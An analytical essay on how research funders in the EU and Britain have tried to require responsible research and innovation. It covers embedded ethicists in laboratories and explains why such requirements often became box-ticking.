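The Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships gave ethics more weight, at least formally. Applicants had to fill in a table of ethical issues, which a separate board dealt with. But the programme told the evaluators who ranked the proposals not to look at ethical issues. This meant that an applicant's thinking about ethics could not make the proposal more likely to win, though there is a case for leaving such questions to specialists. Interviewees described applicants simply filling in the boxes.

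In security research, official texts mentioned consulting citizens, but the "citizens" were practitioners, public authorities and industry representatives. One interviewee from the nuclear programme said a "real technical problem needs to be solved without the public". Others in the programme found public engagement helpful, though partly because it made people more willing to accept their research.

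Food and agriculture did best, but little of this was due to RRI. The programme already favoured a "multi-actor approach", in which farmers, companies and others took part in the research, and Tabarés and colleagues describe this as responsible practice that did not come from the Commission's RRI policy. Even here, ethics usually meant consent forms, a privacy policy and a plan for handling data. Larger questions, such as who should have rights to the genetic resources of modified plants, got less attention. When one participant tried to introduce RRI into a project, colleagues reacted as if accused of having acted irresponsibly until then.

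The most encouraging example comes from climate and environment research. One interviewee said that some project reviews had praised work on RRI, and that this led other partners to involve more outsiders in their later proposals. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that researchers respond when reviewers show interest.

### How RRI lost its place in EU funding

RRI's position inside the Commission had been weak from the start. Griessler, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *The Drama of Responsible Research and Innovation*, trace the term to a period of cuts. A new director general for research took office in 2010, and the Commission closed the directorate that dealt with science and society. To make their work look relevant to the new priorities, the remaining staff came up with the phrase "responsible research and innovation" at a day-long brainstorming meeting. The Commission's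 first proposal for Horizon 2020 left RRI out, and officials added it only after the European Parliament asked for changes.

In 2013 the Commission considered four ways to strengthen RRI, ranging from business as usual to a legally binding initiative. It chose "improved business as usual", as Owen and colleagues recall in their 2021 retrospective. In 2015 a new research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, announced three different goals: open innovation, open science and openness to the world. RRI now had to compete with these goals. In 2019 the Commission dissolved the unit responsible for Science with and for Society and moved its parts into a unit for open science.

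RRI's supporters were divided. Griessler and colleagues, who had worked on many RRI projects, describe a split between officials who wanted something simple and measurable and academics who thought the six keys were intellectually weak. The academics still needed the officials' money. Some who were paid to promote RRI met the funder's requirements by following the keys in formal project reports, but pursued the work they believed in much more freely in their scholarly papers.

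Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027, no longer treats RRI as a cross-cutting issue. Supporters had petitioned to keep it, and Parltrack's *103 Amendments of José BLANCO LÓPEZ related to 2018/0224(COD)* includes a proposal from one member of the European Parliament to write it into the law. The final text kept RRI only as one operational objective among others, along with non-binding language about involving citizens. The separate programme also ended. Its nearest successor has €400 million for 14 lines of action, several of which have little to do with RRI.

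Open science, one of the old keys, did much better. Horizon Europe's reviewers assess it, including access to results and data management, as part of a proposal's scientific excellence. Owen and colleagues think Horizon Europe may be the first public funding programme to do this. The assessment can also cover citizen involvement, so some of RRI's wider purpose may survive. But the part of RRI that became an evaluation criterion was the one reviewers could check most easily, and researchers can publish all their data without considering whether the project should go ahead.

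The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets out the next programme, for 2028 to 2034. According to von Schomberg and Böschen (2025), in *Advancing Open, Responsible Research and Innovation*, RRI is no longer even an operational objective. They object to the proposal's language about helping society to accept new technologies, because RRI was supposed to examine whether a technology deserved acceptance. Von Schomberg wrote the best-known definition of RRI, so he is hardly neutral about its removal.

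The proposal is not yet law. *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (Ehler, 2026) set out a draft response for one of the Parliament's committees in March, and EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2025/0543/COD COM (2025) 543* lists the procedure as ongoing. The Parliament rescued RRI once before, when the Commission left it out of Horizon 2020.

### Britain in 2026

In Britain, RRI is now a regular part of the application form but has almost disappeared from the main strategy. UKRI (2026) published a five-year strategy in July, covering a budget of more than £9 billion a year. It uses the phrase "responsible innovation" once, in a passage on engineering biology. UKRI also lists "responsible and trustworthy AI" among its six priorities for artificial intelligence and promises more public dialogue, but most of the document is about discovery, economic growth and helping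 companies expand.

The application form matters more to applicants. UKRI's *Responsive mode opportunities in the Funding Service* lists "ethics and responsible research innovation" as one of five core sections in every responsive mode application. This kind of grant produced eight mentions of responsible innovation in eight years. Applicants can see the criteria that assessors will use. A later version, UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, includes the section in most opportunities. Critics of both EPSRC and Horizon 2020 had asked for something close to this.

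Keyword searches can no longer measure progress, because UKRI's application section puts the term RRI in nearly every application. Finding out whether the section has any effect would require comparing the answers with the scores and checking whether projects with poor answers lost funding or had to change their plans. Because the section combines RRI with ordinary research ethics, some applicants may answer it mainly with consent forms and safety procedures, as many did in Horizon 2020.

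Universities are writing guidance for applicants. The University of Glasgow's *Responsible Research and Innovation Guidance for IAA Applicants*, for researchers seeking UKRI money to put their results to use, describes RRI as a way to achieve "positive societal impact" by dealing with unintended harms and risks. That advice is useful for the heat-patch team, but it largely assumes the patch is worthwhile. A notice on Contracts Finder, the UK government's procurement site, seeks training for staff who handle engineering and physical sciences funding. The training covers how to assess RRI in proposals and recognise good examples that go by another name, which the keyword searches could not find.

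Assessors may not have much time for this. UKRI wants to cut the typical wait for a decision on applicant-led grants from 195 days to 90 by 2031, partly by simplifying its requirements. It also plans to use review stages during projects more often, and in one £500 million programme it expects projects to stop early if they are "not delivering". These reviews resemble the stage gate that held up SPICE, except that the criteria are whether a project is making good use of public money and meeting its targets.

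## What did ethicists and social scientists inside laboratories change?

Scientists answer an application form's questions about consequences before their work starts, often before they know what the difficult choices will be. Some funders have instead paid for an ethicist or social scientist to be present while the scientists choose materials, plan experiments and argue about what to do next. These ethicists and social scientists varied a good deal in how close they got to the work and in what they could do there.

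| Arrangement | Where the ethicists worked | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project (US) | In universities, on separate grants | Publish research and advise |
| Socio-Technical Integration Research (many countries) | In a laboratory, usually for 12 weeks | Ask questions |
| SynBERC (US) | In the research centre, leading its work on ethics and security | Make proposals to the centre's leaders |
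| Human Brain Project (EU) | In a division of the project | Write opinions and advise |
| BrisSynBio (UK) | In four research groups and in the centre's management | Train, advise and organise events |

As far as the published accounts show, nobody listed in the table could delay an experiment as EPSRC's panel delayed the SPICE balloon, so they had to rely on persuasion.

### Ethics research beside the Human Genome Project

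The American genome programme set aside 5% of its budget for ethics, work that became known as ELSI (ethical, legal and social implications). Most of the money funded separate research projects, so a grant holder could study genetic discrimination for years without meeting anyone who sequenced DNA.

By 2003 ELSI had a poor reputation in Washington. Smolka and Fisher recount in *Technology assessment in science and engineering* that critics thought ELSI could not influence the science because the two ran in parallel. That year Congress passed a law on nanotechnology research, a field it feared might become as controversial as genetics. The law required "integrating research on societal, ethical, and environmental concerns" with the technical work, partly to avoid repeating what politicians saw as ELSI's failure.

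That verdict seems a little harsh. Much of ELSI's research was about what insurers and employers might do with genetic information, and more time in the laboratory would not have settled that. In 2008 Congress banned health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. How much ELSI contributed to the law is unclear, because patients' groups and scientists also campaigned for it.

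Some of the critics also proposed replacements. Erik Fisher, who co-wrote the account of ELSI's reputation, invented one of the best-known alternatives. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, in 2006 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government funder of research, assigned the anthropologists Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett to design another, a "post-ELSI" way to work with biologists.

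### Questions at the laboratory bench

Fisher was a doctoral student when Congress passed the nanotechnology law, and wanted to know what "integrating" could mean in practice. He worked with an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado and developed a method called Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). In a typical study, a researcher spends 12 weeks in a laboratory, watches the work, attends meetings and talks regularly with individual scientists about their current decisions.

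For these conversations the two people use a sheet of paper divided into four boxes. Suppose an engineer on the heat-patch team is about to order glue:

1. **Opportunity.** They identify a decision that is still open, in this case how to attach the patch to the skin.
2. **Considerations.** The engineer lists what matters, such as price and whether the glue holds on sweaty skin. When the embedded researcher asks if there is anything else, the engineer realises that crews will be peeling off hundreds of patches a day in the middle of a field.
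3. **Alternatives.** They write down the other options, which now include a washable strap.
4. **Outcomes.** The engineer orders some straps to test, or orders the glue anyway, and they note the choice and the reasons for it.

They fill in new sheets as the work goes on. In the standard version of the method, the embedded researcher has no list of concerns to promote. If the engineer never thinks of the used patches, the embedded researcher can keep asking questions but isn't supposed to campaign about litter. Smolka and Fisher describe a second version that lets embedded researchers introduce their own values, but say few published studies, if any, have been designed that way.

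Fisher calls the intended effect midstream modulation. "Midstream" is the period after a funder has chosen a project and before there is a product to regulate, and "modulation" means gradual adjustment. The theory has three stages. At first, social considerations affect the work largely unnoticed. Then the scientist notices their influence. Finally, the scientist may deliberately do something differently, and only this last stage counts as a changed decision.

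Fisher used NSF money to recruit ten doctoral students to study two laboratories each, usually in different countries. *STIR*, Fisher and Guston's 2011 report to the NSF, gives the total as 20 laboratories in ten countries. Smolka and Fisher later counted more than 80 studies, including 30 coordinated studies with NSF support.

### What the questions changed

The best-known change comes from Fisher's pilot study. In *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*, Stavrianakis recalls Fisher telling the story to him and other new recruits. A PhD student had called an experimental material "messy". The laboratory's director had specified that material and no other, but Fisher and the student spent several weeks discussing its problems and possible alternatives. The student, who had become concerned about contamination and disposal, then switched to a catalyst that was better for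 both the environment and the experiment, and that gave the laboratory a new line of research.

Fisher and Guston report several changes from the later studies:

- Members of one laboratory started wearing their lab coats again.
- A researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials into the ordinary rubbish and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous waste.
- A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.
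- A researcher who was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates changed the focus from the wet cycle to the dry cycle, which turned out to be far more revealing.

These are real but small decisions. The studies more often recorded changes in how scientists talked. Many at first denied making any decisions, and one later exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!"

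Daan Schuurbiers's account of the lab coats in *What happens in the Lab* (2011) makes it less obvious how much of the change his method caused. Schuurbiers, the embedded researcher, had noticed people opening cupboards while still wearing gloves that might have had a harmful chemical on them. He mentioned this in a talk to the whole group, which led to a fierce argument about safety rules. One scientist had already been thinking of wearing a lab coat again, and did so after the talk, on seeing a colleague in one. An outsider clearly helped, but a good safety officer might have done the same without 12 weeks of conversations.

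Schuurbiers worked with eight PhD students, four in the Netherlands and four in Arizona. He questioned half of them regularly and interviewed the others only at the start and end. Having a comparison group helps, but both groups were tiny, and he did not follow the comparison group's daily work. He admits that it is hard to pinpoint what prompted the learning. One student found a calculation error while preparing for both a conversation with him and a work meeting, and gave some credit to each.

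The larger questions had less effect on the work. One student said they had already chosen to clone a mouse gene instead of a human one, and the conversation brought out one reason, which was that putting "a piece of human" into a microbe felt wrong. Others noticed they had contradicted themselves about whether anyone can judge the social value of research in advance. Schuurbiers values these discussions for the reflection itself and does not claim that they visibly changed practice.

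A year and a half after one of Schuurbiers's studies, the laboratory's director said that only some of the changes had lasted. The director thought these were the ones related to what the student already wanted from the research.

Almost all these results rest on the embedded researchers' own reports. Fisher documented his own pilot study, and he and Guston reported to their funder on a project they ran themselves. Schuurbiers both questioned the scientists and wrote the account. They quote the scientists at length and include some awkward cases, so there is no reason to think they invented the changes. But they chose which episodes to report, and they had spent months hoping to see an effect.

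### Useful to whom?

Stavrianakis, an anthropologist, had a more serious complaint, that STIR had made him an instrument of the scientists' own aims. He used the four-box sheet more than a hundred times in a laboratory in Basel, Switzerland. One scientist there was developing a better way to produce an antibiotic for drug-resistant infections. Few pharmaceutical companies were investing in antibiotics, so when Stavrianakis asked about alternatives, the scientist suggested also approaching cosmetics companies, because the drug worked against acne.

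Stavrianakis wrote this down and gave the scientist a copy. He noticed no discomfort in the scientist about moving from a global health problem to a skin product. About a week later, the scientist said that a large pharmaceutical company had hired him. The exercise had recorded the scientist's reasons accurately but gave neither of them much occasion to question those reasons.

The dispute became open at a STIR workshop in 2010. Schuurbiers presented his conversations about the values behind research, and Fisher asked why he should care about the conversations if they had led to nothing. Schuurbiers objected that Fisher was now demanding consequences. Fisher said consequences were not a strict condition but would be a "surefire way" to convince him.

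Fisher had a point, because otherwise almost any interesting conversation could count as a success. But the easiest consequences to produce in a laboratory are improvements the laboratory already wants. Fisher had also told his recruits that one of their goals was to disprove the idea that social scientists slow research down. An embedded researcher with that goal has little reason to ask whether the research should stop.

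Some of the evidence from industry supports Stavrianakis. *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) describes how Steven Flipse tried the method with five researchers at DSM, a Dutch chemicals and nutrition company, who were designing a microbe to make a product currently made from petroleum. Flipse interviewed each of them 12 times and added an economic perspective to the sheet, because a company has to consider its business as well as the science.

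One of the five researchers wanted to present results at a conference, but the business department had refused. He first argued that sharing results was good for science, but after discussing it with Flipse, he made a case based on sustainability and the company's interests. By the last interview he had permission to speak, though Flipse had also raised the matter with executives, so the new argument may not have been the only reason. Another researcher looked for information, including on sustainability, that would persuade managers to use a certain machine. A third looked for more convincing ways to present a research method to the team.

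These people had learned something useful about their company, and the machine may have been a good idea, but much of what they learned was how to get their way. Among the more substantial cases, one researcher organised a symposium on communicating results, including environmental ones, and another concluded that an independent body should check the company's environmental calculations, which DSM was already arranging. Before the study, four of the five saw the interviews as an addition to their work. Afterwards all five called them part of the job, although they said so to the person who had interviewed them for months.

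Fisher defended the method by telling his recruits that attempts to control science from outside had been ineffective, and that scientists had a great deal of autonomy whether people liked it or not. On this view, small changes are the realistic gain, and they are best made before a laboratory has built years of work on a particular material. Replacing a catalyst costs very little in a student's experiment but could be ruinous in a factory.

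The defence works best for materials, waste and safety, which bench researchers can often control, but it has limits even there. The laboratory that discussed its nanomaterial waste never worked out whether the waste was hazardous, and the researcher who had called the meeting said the exercise might have been a "waste of time". He and the embedded researcher later began writing an article arguing that such discussions reveal gaps in policy. They probably do, but a policymaker still has to hear about the gaps and fill them.

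Stavrianakis's argument is stronger on questions of purpose. A heat-patch engineer can choose a strap over glue, but probably lacks the authority to tell the growers to provide shade instead. Smolka and Fisher accept part of this criticism. They point out that many of a technology's effects appear only when companies scale it up and it spreads, and they want to combine STIR with methods for studying the whole field. There is also little evidence that small changes add up to larger ones, since most of the studies ended after 12 weeks.

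### SynBERC

Rabinow wanted a bigger role than STIR offered. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, he and Bennett argued that collaboration with biologists takes "more than observation and advice", because ethicists and scientists are working on shared problems. They had a chance to try this at the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), a group of university laboratories led from Berkeley. Synthetic biology tries to make living things easier to engineer, for example by programming microbes to produce fuels or drugs. The NSF provided about $23.3 million and required the centre to study the ethical, security and social aspects of its work. Rabinow took charge of that research.

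Rabinow's work with the centre ended badly. GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011) reprints an account by Jennifer Gollan of the *New York Times*, who spoke to both sides. Rabinow said he had proposed practical ways to improve security and prepare for a disaster, and that the centre had largely ignored them. He feared that someone could use synthetic DNA to build a deadly virus, and he called the scientists' attitude "profoundly irresponsible".

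Jay Keasling, the centre's director, said that Rabinow had neither explained what he wanted to do nor done it. Kevin Costa, its administrative director, said that Rabinow never produced a handbook that the scientists and companies could understand. The companies had also asked for advice on talking to the public after an accident, which Costa said they never got. Rabinow replied that his work was not difficult to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility. The centre said that its DNA and proteins were like those biologists had used since the 1970s and posed no new threat.

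In March 2010 the NSF reported that parts of the security research seemed "primarily observational" and that progress would require a change of leadership. Rabinow had himself argued that collaboration needed more than observation. Six months later Drew Endy, a bioengineer who was already the centre's strategic director, replaced him as head of the work. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until July 2011 and then resigned. Three of his doctoral students also left, including Stavrianakis, who had therefore been through a different kind of failed collaboration before he became the sharpest critic of STIR.

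The NSF's report gives the leadership's side some support, since it came from an outside body and predates the public quarrel, but it does not show that the centre would have acted on a better handbook. Both sides largely agree that the security proposals were not carried out. Rabinow blamed the scientists' indifference. Costa said the centre wanted to implement the proposals but had no "champion", because the scientists were waiting for Rabinow to lead and Rabinow was waiting for them to show more enthusiasm.

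So nobody inside the centre had a clear duty to turn a proposal into a decision. Only the NSF had obvious power over everyone involved, and the recorded result of its intervention was a new person in charge of ethics and security, not a new security measure. The NSF could have told the centre to adopt a plan by a certain date or explain publicly why it would not. That would also have tested Rabinow, who would have had to produce a plan specific enough to adopt.

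The centre's later work has a better reputation among its successors. EBRC (2019), a consortium that grew out of SynBERC, credits its Policy & Practices group with developing and promoting leading examples of responsible work. This is an organisation's account of its own history, so it is not strong evidence that the change of leadership solved the problem.

### A permanent place in the organisation

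The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and built computing tools for brain research, gave its ethicists and social scientists their own division. They wrote formal opinions for the rest of the project. A 2017 opinion covered data protection and privacy, a concern because the project wanted to use patients' medical data. A 2018 opinion covered dual use, which usually means civilian research that armies could also use. The ethicists broadened the term to include political, security and intelligence uses.

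Working groups on data governance and dual use took up these subjects. Through them, the opinions could reach the people who ran the project, which most ELSI research had no way to do. But a working group is a procedure, and by the standard used for SPICE it would count as a changed decision only if it led to something like withholding a dataset, redesigning a computing tool or turning down a partner.

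BrisSynBio, a synthetic biology centre at the University of Bristol, is a better documented case. Pansera, Owen and colleagues followed it from 2014 to 2019 for *Embedding Responsible Innovation within Synthetic Biology research and innovation* (2020). EPSRC and its sister council for biology had made RI a condition of the centre's funding, and the director was sympathetic. A resident philosopher worked alongside the scientists and later became a deputy director. Two social scientists helped run the programme, and RI researchers worked within four of the centre's research groups.

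One project brought in a theatre company, which spent 18 months with the scientists developing a play set ten years in the future. In the play, scientists have engineered a treatment for depression that releases drugs inside the body at certain times. The company performed it in a flat, where BrisSynBio researchers sat among the audience and debated with them afterwards. One researcher described colleagues realising that such a treatment could also be used to manipulate people's emotions. The centre's manager had expected a public engagement exercise and was surprised by how much the play affected the scientists.

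Yet Pansera and colleagues looked for changes in the research and found very few. The manager, who was also looking, told the interviewers, "I'm struggling to understand why we struggle to find those examples!"

One scientist said he had learned, through RI activities and conversations in bars and elsewhere, that people worried most about engineered organisms that could escape and multiply. He had therefore started to work more on systems that use a cell's chemistry but can't reproduce. This is a much more important change than wearing a lab coat, and it is close to what Collingridge meant by corrigibility, since mistakes are easier to correct when the system can't reproduce. But this is one person's account of his own motives, and the conversations in bars may have influenced him as much as the programme did.

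The study probably gives a flattering picture of the centre, because it relied mainly on 12 interviews, mostly with people enthusiastic about RI, and two of its authors had helped to deliver the programme. Even so, it reports that RI had little effect outside a core group of volunteers. This disappointing result is more believable because these biases would likely have favoured a better one.

Pansera and colleagues conclude that reflection, inclusion and anticipation don't necessarily change daily practice without institutional support, openness to change and some way of recording the effects. Their findings are good evidence that these activities alone may not change practice. The remedy is less certain, because BrisSynBio already had more support than most laboratories could hope for, including a funder's mandate, dedicated staff, a friendly director and a philosopher in management. If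 that was not enough, the remedy needs a more specific definition of "support".

Their interviews suggest that the RI programme was limited by the same career pressures that had put other scientists off EPSRC's policy. Many scientists at the centre also saw no direct benefit in RI. The people working on RI kept some distance from those working on commercial uses, although many of the hardest questions arise from a company's plans for a product. The government had funded the centre partly to stimulate economic growth, and the RI programme did not change that goal.

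The centre had also decided not to require projects to use RI. Staff thought that compulsion would make scientists hostile, and Pansera and colleagues agree that RI should invite people in and not feel like a bureaucratic burden. They may be right about the hostility, but the study had no compulsory programme for comparison. As a middle course, the centre could have let scientists choose their methods but still asked each project leader once a year what had changed and why, and given someone the authority to send back poor answers.

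## Why did the requirements so often become box-ticking?

BrisSynBio's staff chose not to require responsible innovation. Where funders did ask for it, many researchers wrote a paragraph or filled in a table and carried on as before. Some were probably cynical, but sincere people in well-run organisations can end up doing the same.

### Keeping the policy away from the work

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many offices, plans and procedures that seem to do little for their actual work, largely because governments, funders and the public expect them. A university with an ethics office looks like a proper university, which helps it win grants whether or not the office improves any research.

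The new office becomes a problem when it interferes with research. A laboratory that really consulted people would publish more slowly, so the university keeps the policy but leaves the scientists alone. It doesn't inspect them too closely, because an inspection would expose the gap between the policy and what they do. This is called decoupling, and it doesn't require anyone to lie, since everyone can assume that everyone else is acting in good faith.

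In *What drives change?*, Biegelbauer, Wiarda and colleagues (2025) studied eight "change labs", groups that were trying to establish RRI in research organisations, funders and a standards body. Members of one lab were shocked to find that project officers only had to tick a box to record whether a project had followed RRI principles, and ticking "yes" creates no further work for anyone.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a second kind of decoupling, in which people carry out a policy, often conscientiously, but it does little to achieve its purpose. They thought this kind was becoming more common as outsiders demanded more evidence of compliance. Checking whether people have followed a policy is fairly easy, and much easier than checking whether it works.

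Requirements can become box-ticking even when everyone is trying. Stahl, Portillo and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Responsible Innovation*, describe trying to help two British research teams develop better RI plans. One team had 12 months to study how consumers' preferences could shape the design of everyday products, and had already covered RI in detail in its proposal. Its members gave interviews, filled in an online self-assessment and held a workshop with a deck of cards about ethics. They found the exercises very time-consuming. Stahl and colleagues then sent back questions to help the team write a fuller plan, but their own project was running alongside the team's, which left little chance to agree on a plan and carry it out before the year ended.

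The team said afterwards that the exercises had been worth the time because they made members think hard about possible harms and helped with their ethics application. But an inspector who found the interviews, self-assessment and workshop all in order would not have learned whether the research had changed. Closer inspection is a good remedy for the first kind of decoupling, but it does little about the second and could encourage it.

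### Shrinking the demand

People also narrow a broad demand to something they already do, which is called domestication. If the heat-patch team's university already sends scientists into schools, the team can easily reduce "engage" to a school visit.

Some of the 14 people Stahl and colleagues interviewed in two linked research programmes understood responsible research as research ethics, integrity and accountability to the people who would use the results. These are important, but they leave out whether the research should happen. At the standards body in Biegelbauer and colleagues' study, many employees reportedly thought "their only responsibility is to include actors". Their job was to bring parties together to negotiate standards, so they had kept the part of RI they were already doing.

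In its early stages, domestication is hard to tell apart from success. Another of the labs found that people easily understood some parts of RRI, such as gender equality, which made those parts easier to introduce. A sensible organiser would start with them, but the organisation may then never get to the parts that nobody recognises.

### Adding duties and removing none

Overload is a simpler explanation. Funders add a duty without reducing the researcher's teaching, papers or grant applications. The people Stahl and colleagues interviewed named time as a prominent barrier, and all but two of them were working on 12-month projects. One interviewee said that everybody accepts the hours spent on ethics forms because they are required, but nobody sets aside time to think about what the research might lead to, since a task that isn't mandatory is "not part of your job in a way".

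Yet both programmes required a section on RI in their proposals, without requiring any hours to carry out the plan. EPSRC asks for RI plans of up to 200 words, and some interviewees who had also written these said the exercise could be mainly "funding driven".

Fear of extra work can do damage before a new requirement takes effect. When a group at the Austrian Institute of Technology began working on the ethics of artificial intelligence, some colleagues expected more bureaucracy. Their expectation was based on experience, since a member of the group said that people often encounter data protection rules as complex forms and an extra burden.

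Overload also makes the other problems worse. A researcher with only an hour for RI will probably spend it on a familiar routine, and a manager with no spare time has a good reason not to inspect the result.

### The attempt to measure responsibility

An official who oversees thousands of projects can't read each one closely, so they need something to count. In 2014 the European Commission had an expert group work on indicators for RRI. Roger Strand, the group's chair, and Jack Spaapen, its rapporteur, look back on that work in a chapter of *Assessment of Responsible Innovation* (Yaghmaei and van de Poel, 2021).

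The Commission defined RRI for the group through its six keys and wanted "SMART" indicators (specific, measurable, attainable, relevant and timely). Strand and Spaapen thought this missed the point. They complained that the Commission's leaflets presented RRI as something officials could verify by a "box-ticking exercise", with questions such as whether a project had ethical issues and had dealt with them appropriately.

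So the group chose not to follow its brief exactly. Its 2015 report offers a large set of mostly qualitative indicators and lets researchers and the people affected by their work choose the ones that suit them. The group reasoned that a health study and a study of radiation from phone masts raise different problems. It also proposed two more keys, sustainability and social justice.

Some of the indicators were good. One was whether discussions with outsiders had led to documented changes in research or funding priorities, which is close to requiring a changed decision. Another was whether an ethics committee could raise any issue it liked or had to keep to a fixed list.

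Other indicators were hard to use. One concerned an institution's attention to "normative tensions" around research integrity. An institution with a rule about who may be named as an author of a paper, for example, would also have to show that its researchers discussed the pressures that work against the rule. Strand and Spaapen admit that even understanding this indicator takes some knowledge of theory, but reply that people who govern science ought to have it. Perhaps they should, but officials working to deadlines were always likely to prefer numerical indicators.

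The Commission's research department was losing interest in RRI before the group had finished, and the group increasingly wrote for national funders and universities instead. By mid-2019 Strand and Spaapen could see little effect on policy, and the two extra keys had made no progress. The group's refusal to supply simple measures probably does not explain this, because a separate EU project, MoRRI, did produce measurable indicators and the Commission still dropped RRI as a theme of its next research programme.

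Strand and Spaapen also mention the more basic problem that nobody had shown that RRI activities lead to more responsible research. Without that evidence, even an accurate count of the activities is a poor measure of how responsible the research is.

### How a measure replaces its aim

Suppose a funder wants farm workers to have some influence over the heat patch. Influence is hard to observe from an office, so the funder counts the team's meetings with workers. This is reasonable at first, because a team that holds meetings probably listens more than one that doesn't.

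Then the number of meetings starts to affect who gets the next grant. The team can raise it by redesigning the patch around what workers want, which might make them keener to come, or by simply booking more meetings, which is much easier. The number goes up but becomes a worse measure of workers' influence. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. After a few years, the funder has good records of meetings but still doesn't know whether a worker has ever changed anything.

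Tools for RI can also become part of box-ticking. Horizon, a British research institute unrelated to the EU programme, helped to create a deck of cards with questions and suggested actions based on the AREA framework. The cards are popular. Horizon's *HoRRIzon 3.0* reports that more than 300 decks have been distributed and that people have used them at more than 50 workshops, conferences and other events. One academic had recommended them to colleagues for "the RRI portion of their grant proposals", which helps the colleagues with their applications but isn't quite the purpose of RI.

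*Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) quotes the cards' makers as warning that it "cannot be considered that RI is done" just because a team has used them. Horizon's *Responsible Innovation Prompt and Practice cards TAS final report Oct 2024* (2024) reports that discussions with the cards changed the course of some publicly funded projects. Such changes are a better sign of success than use of the cards, although here the makers are assessing their own product.

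### Power, acceptance and growth

The political critics of these frameworks think the important choices are made elsewhere, so more time and better measures would not satisfy them. Genus and Stirling argue that European policy tends to start with the technologies that established interests already favour and then look for problems those technologies might solve. If policy started with heat illness instead, it might settle on a solution other than a patch.

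They also think reflexivity has to happen in public. A scientist who privately questions their own motives is not accountable to anyone for the answer. Public engagement doesn't automatically fix this, because the organisers usually decide whom to invite and what to ask. For example, the organisers might invite people to discuss the patch's alarm level but not working hours.

A related complaint is that RRI helps win public acceptance for decisions already taken. Rodríguez and Urueña (2025), in *Innovación y democratización en la política de CTI "responsable"*, find support for this in European Commission documents. In a 2013 text, the Commission hoped that RRI would increase "the appetite of society for innovation". In a 2021 text, it wanted to design new solutions together with citizens "to ensure that there is societal uptake". If uptake is the goal, a consultation that ends with the public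 refusing an innovation has failed. Von Schomberg and Böschen object to similar language in the proposal for 2028, but the 2013 text suggests that such language was there almost from the start.

Rodríguez and Urueña conclude that when competitiveness and wider participation conflict, competitiveness usually wins. Their main recent example is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi argued that strict regulation was holding back innovation and wanted Europe to move from "trying to restrain" AI to understanding how to benefit from it. In 2025 the Commission followed with a strategy that made competitiveness one of the EU's guiding principles.

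They also criticise the habit of assuming that growth, sustainability and inclusion all go together. It means nobody has to say which goal will give way, and in their view this favours growth.

This evidence comes mostly from strategy documents, which show what officials wanted rather than what happened in laboratories. Still, it helps explain why questions about purpose were so often the first to disappear. A funder whose own goal is growth has little reason to reward an applicant who doubts that a technology is needed. Overload alone would not explain the pattern, since an overworked researcher might drop any of the questions.

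The critics set a very high standard, though. EPSRC can't use a grant form to decide whether Britain should pursue economic growth. But a framework can prevent careless use of someone's data even if it doesn't change who holds power.

### In defence of the form

Defenders of these requirements argue that a form makes every team give the matter at least some thought and leaves a record that others can check later. They also say that vague wording lets people adapt a requirement to their own field, and that poor implementation doesn't prove the idea behind a requirement is wrong.

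The UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme offers a partial test. It funded research on systems that act with some independence from people, such as robots and AI software. The University of Southampton's *centre for trustworthy autonomous systems* describes a £33 million programme, with a hub run by three universities and six research nodes. The programme required all research proposals to address responsible research and innovation (RRI) and offered researchers training and tools, so it did much more than add a paragraph about RRI to the end of a funding call.

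Horizon and its colleagues later reviewed the results through a survey and a workshop. The responses suggested that the requirement had helped to "increase and normalise consideration of responsibility in all projects". This supports the first reply, although it does not cover what people decided. Horizon does not report how many people held each view, and it was reviewing work it had helped to deliver.

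The second reply is weaker. Some people didn't know what support was available. Others felt that the resources, and the ideas of responsibility behind them, had little to do with their work. The requirement was open enough to fit many fields, but someone still had to adapt it to each one. Horizon suggests that research programmes should do this, since their staff see the same kinds of problems in one project after another. That seems sensible, and it would also spare a 12-month project from starting from nothing.

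The best example comes from the other team that Stahl and colleagues tried to help. This team, which the programme funded, was training software to spot bullying, self-harm and other dangers in posts on an online counselling company's forums. The interviews, cards and self-assessment raised questions about parental consent and about anonymous data from children under 13. The team and its partners then changed the project's scope so that it no longer needed the younger children's data.

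The decision changed, and in a fairly conventional way, because an ordinary ethics committee would probably have asked about children's consent too. The change may also have made the software worse at noticing when younger children were in trouble, since it had never seen their posts.

Both teams had volunteered for similar exercises. The consumer-products team did them near the start of its project, and the counselling team about halfway through, so starting early can't be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that the counselling team had planned its work as a series of monthly experiments, partly so that it could stop to reflect and adjust, and so could still change a decision when the awkward question came up. This is a guess based on only two projects, but the SPICE balloon fits it too.

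### Twenty-nine reasons

The third reply, that poor implementation does not refute RI, is harder to test. Biegelbauer and colleagues identified 17 factors that help RI take hold in an organisation, including management support, legitimacy, a clear vision and small early successes. They also identified 12 that hinder it, including bureaucracy, strong hierarchies and a lack of money and monitoring.

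Their two detailed cases show how many conditions have to be met. At VTT, a Finnish research organisation, a sustainability programme advanced once leaders had committed to it and put sustainability into the 2021 to 2025 strategy. The ethics group in Austria began with little demand from its colleagues. Over four years, it gained standing inside the institute, partly by working for government ministries, and later benefited from a new EU law on AI and new leaders.

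The list is useful for anyone who wants to introduce RI, but it is weak support for the third reply. It came from a survey and an online workshop with 20 participants, who had been promoting the changes. Every lab had already changed something, so the study provides little evidence about organisations where nothing happened. It also can't show which factors matter most. Biegelbauer and colleagues acknowledge that some factors can help in one place and hinder in another. Because there are 29 factors, a defender can always find one that explains a failure after the event.

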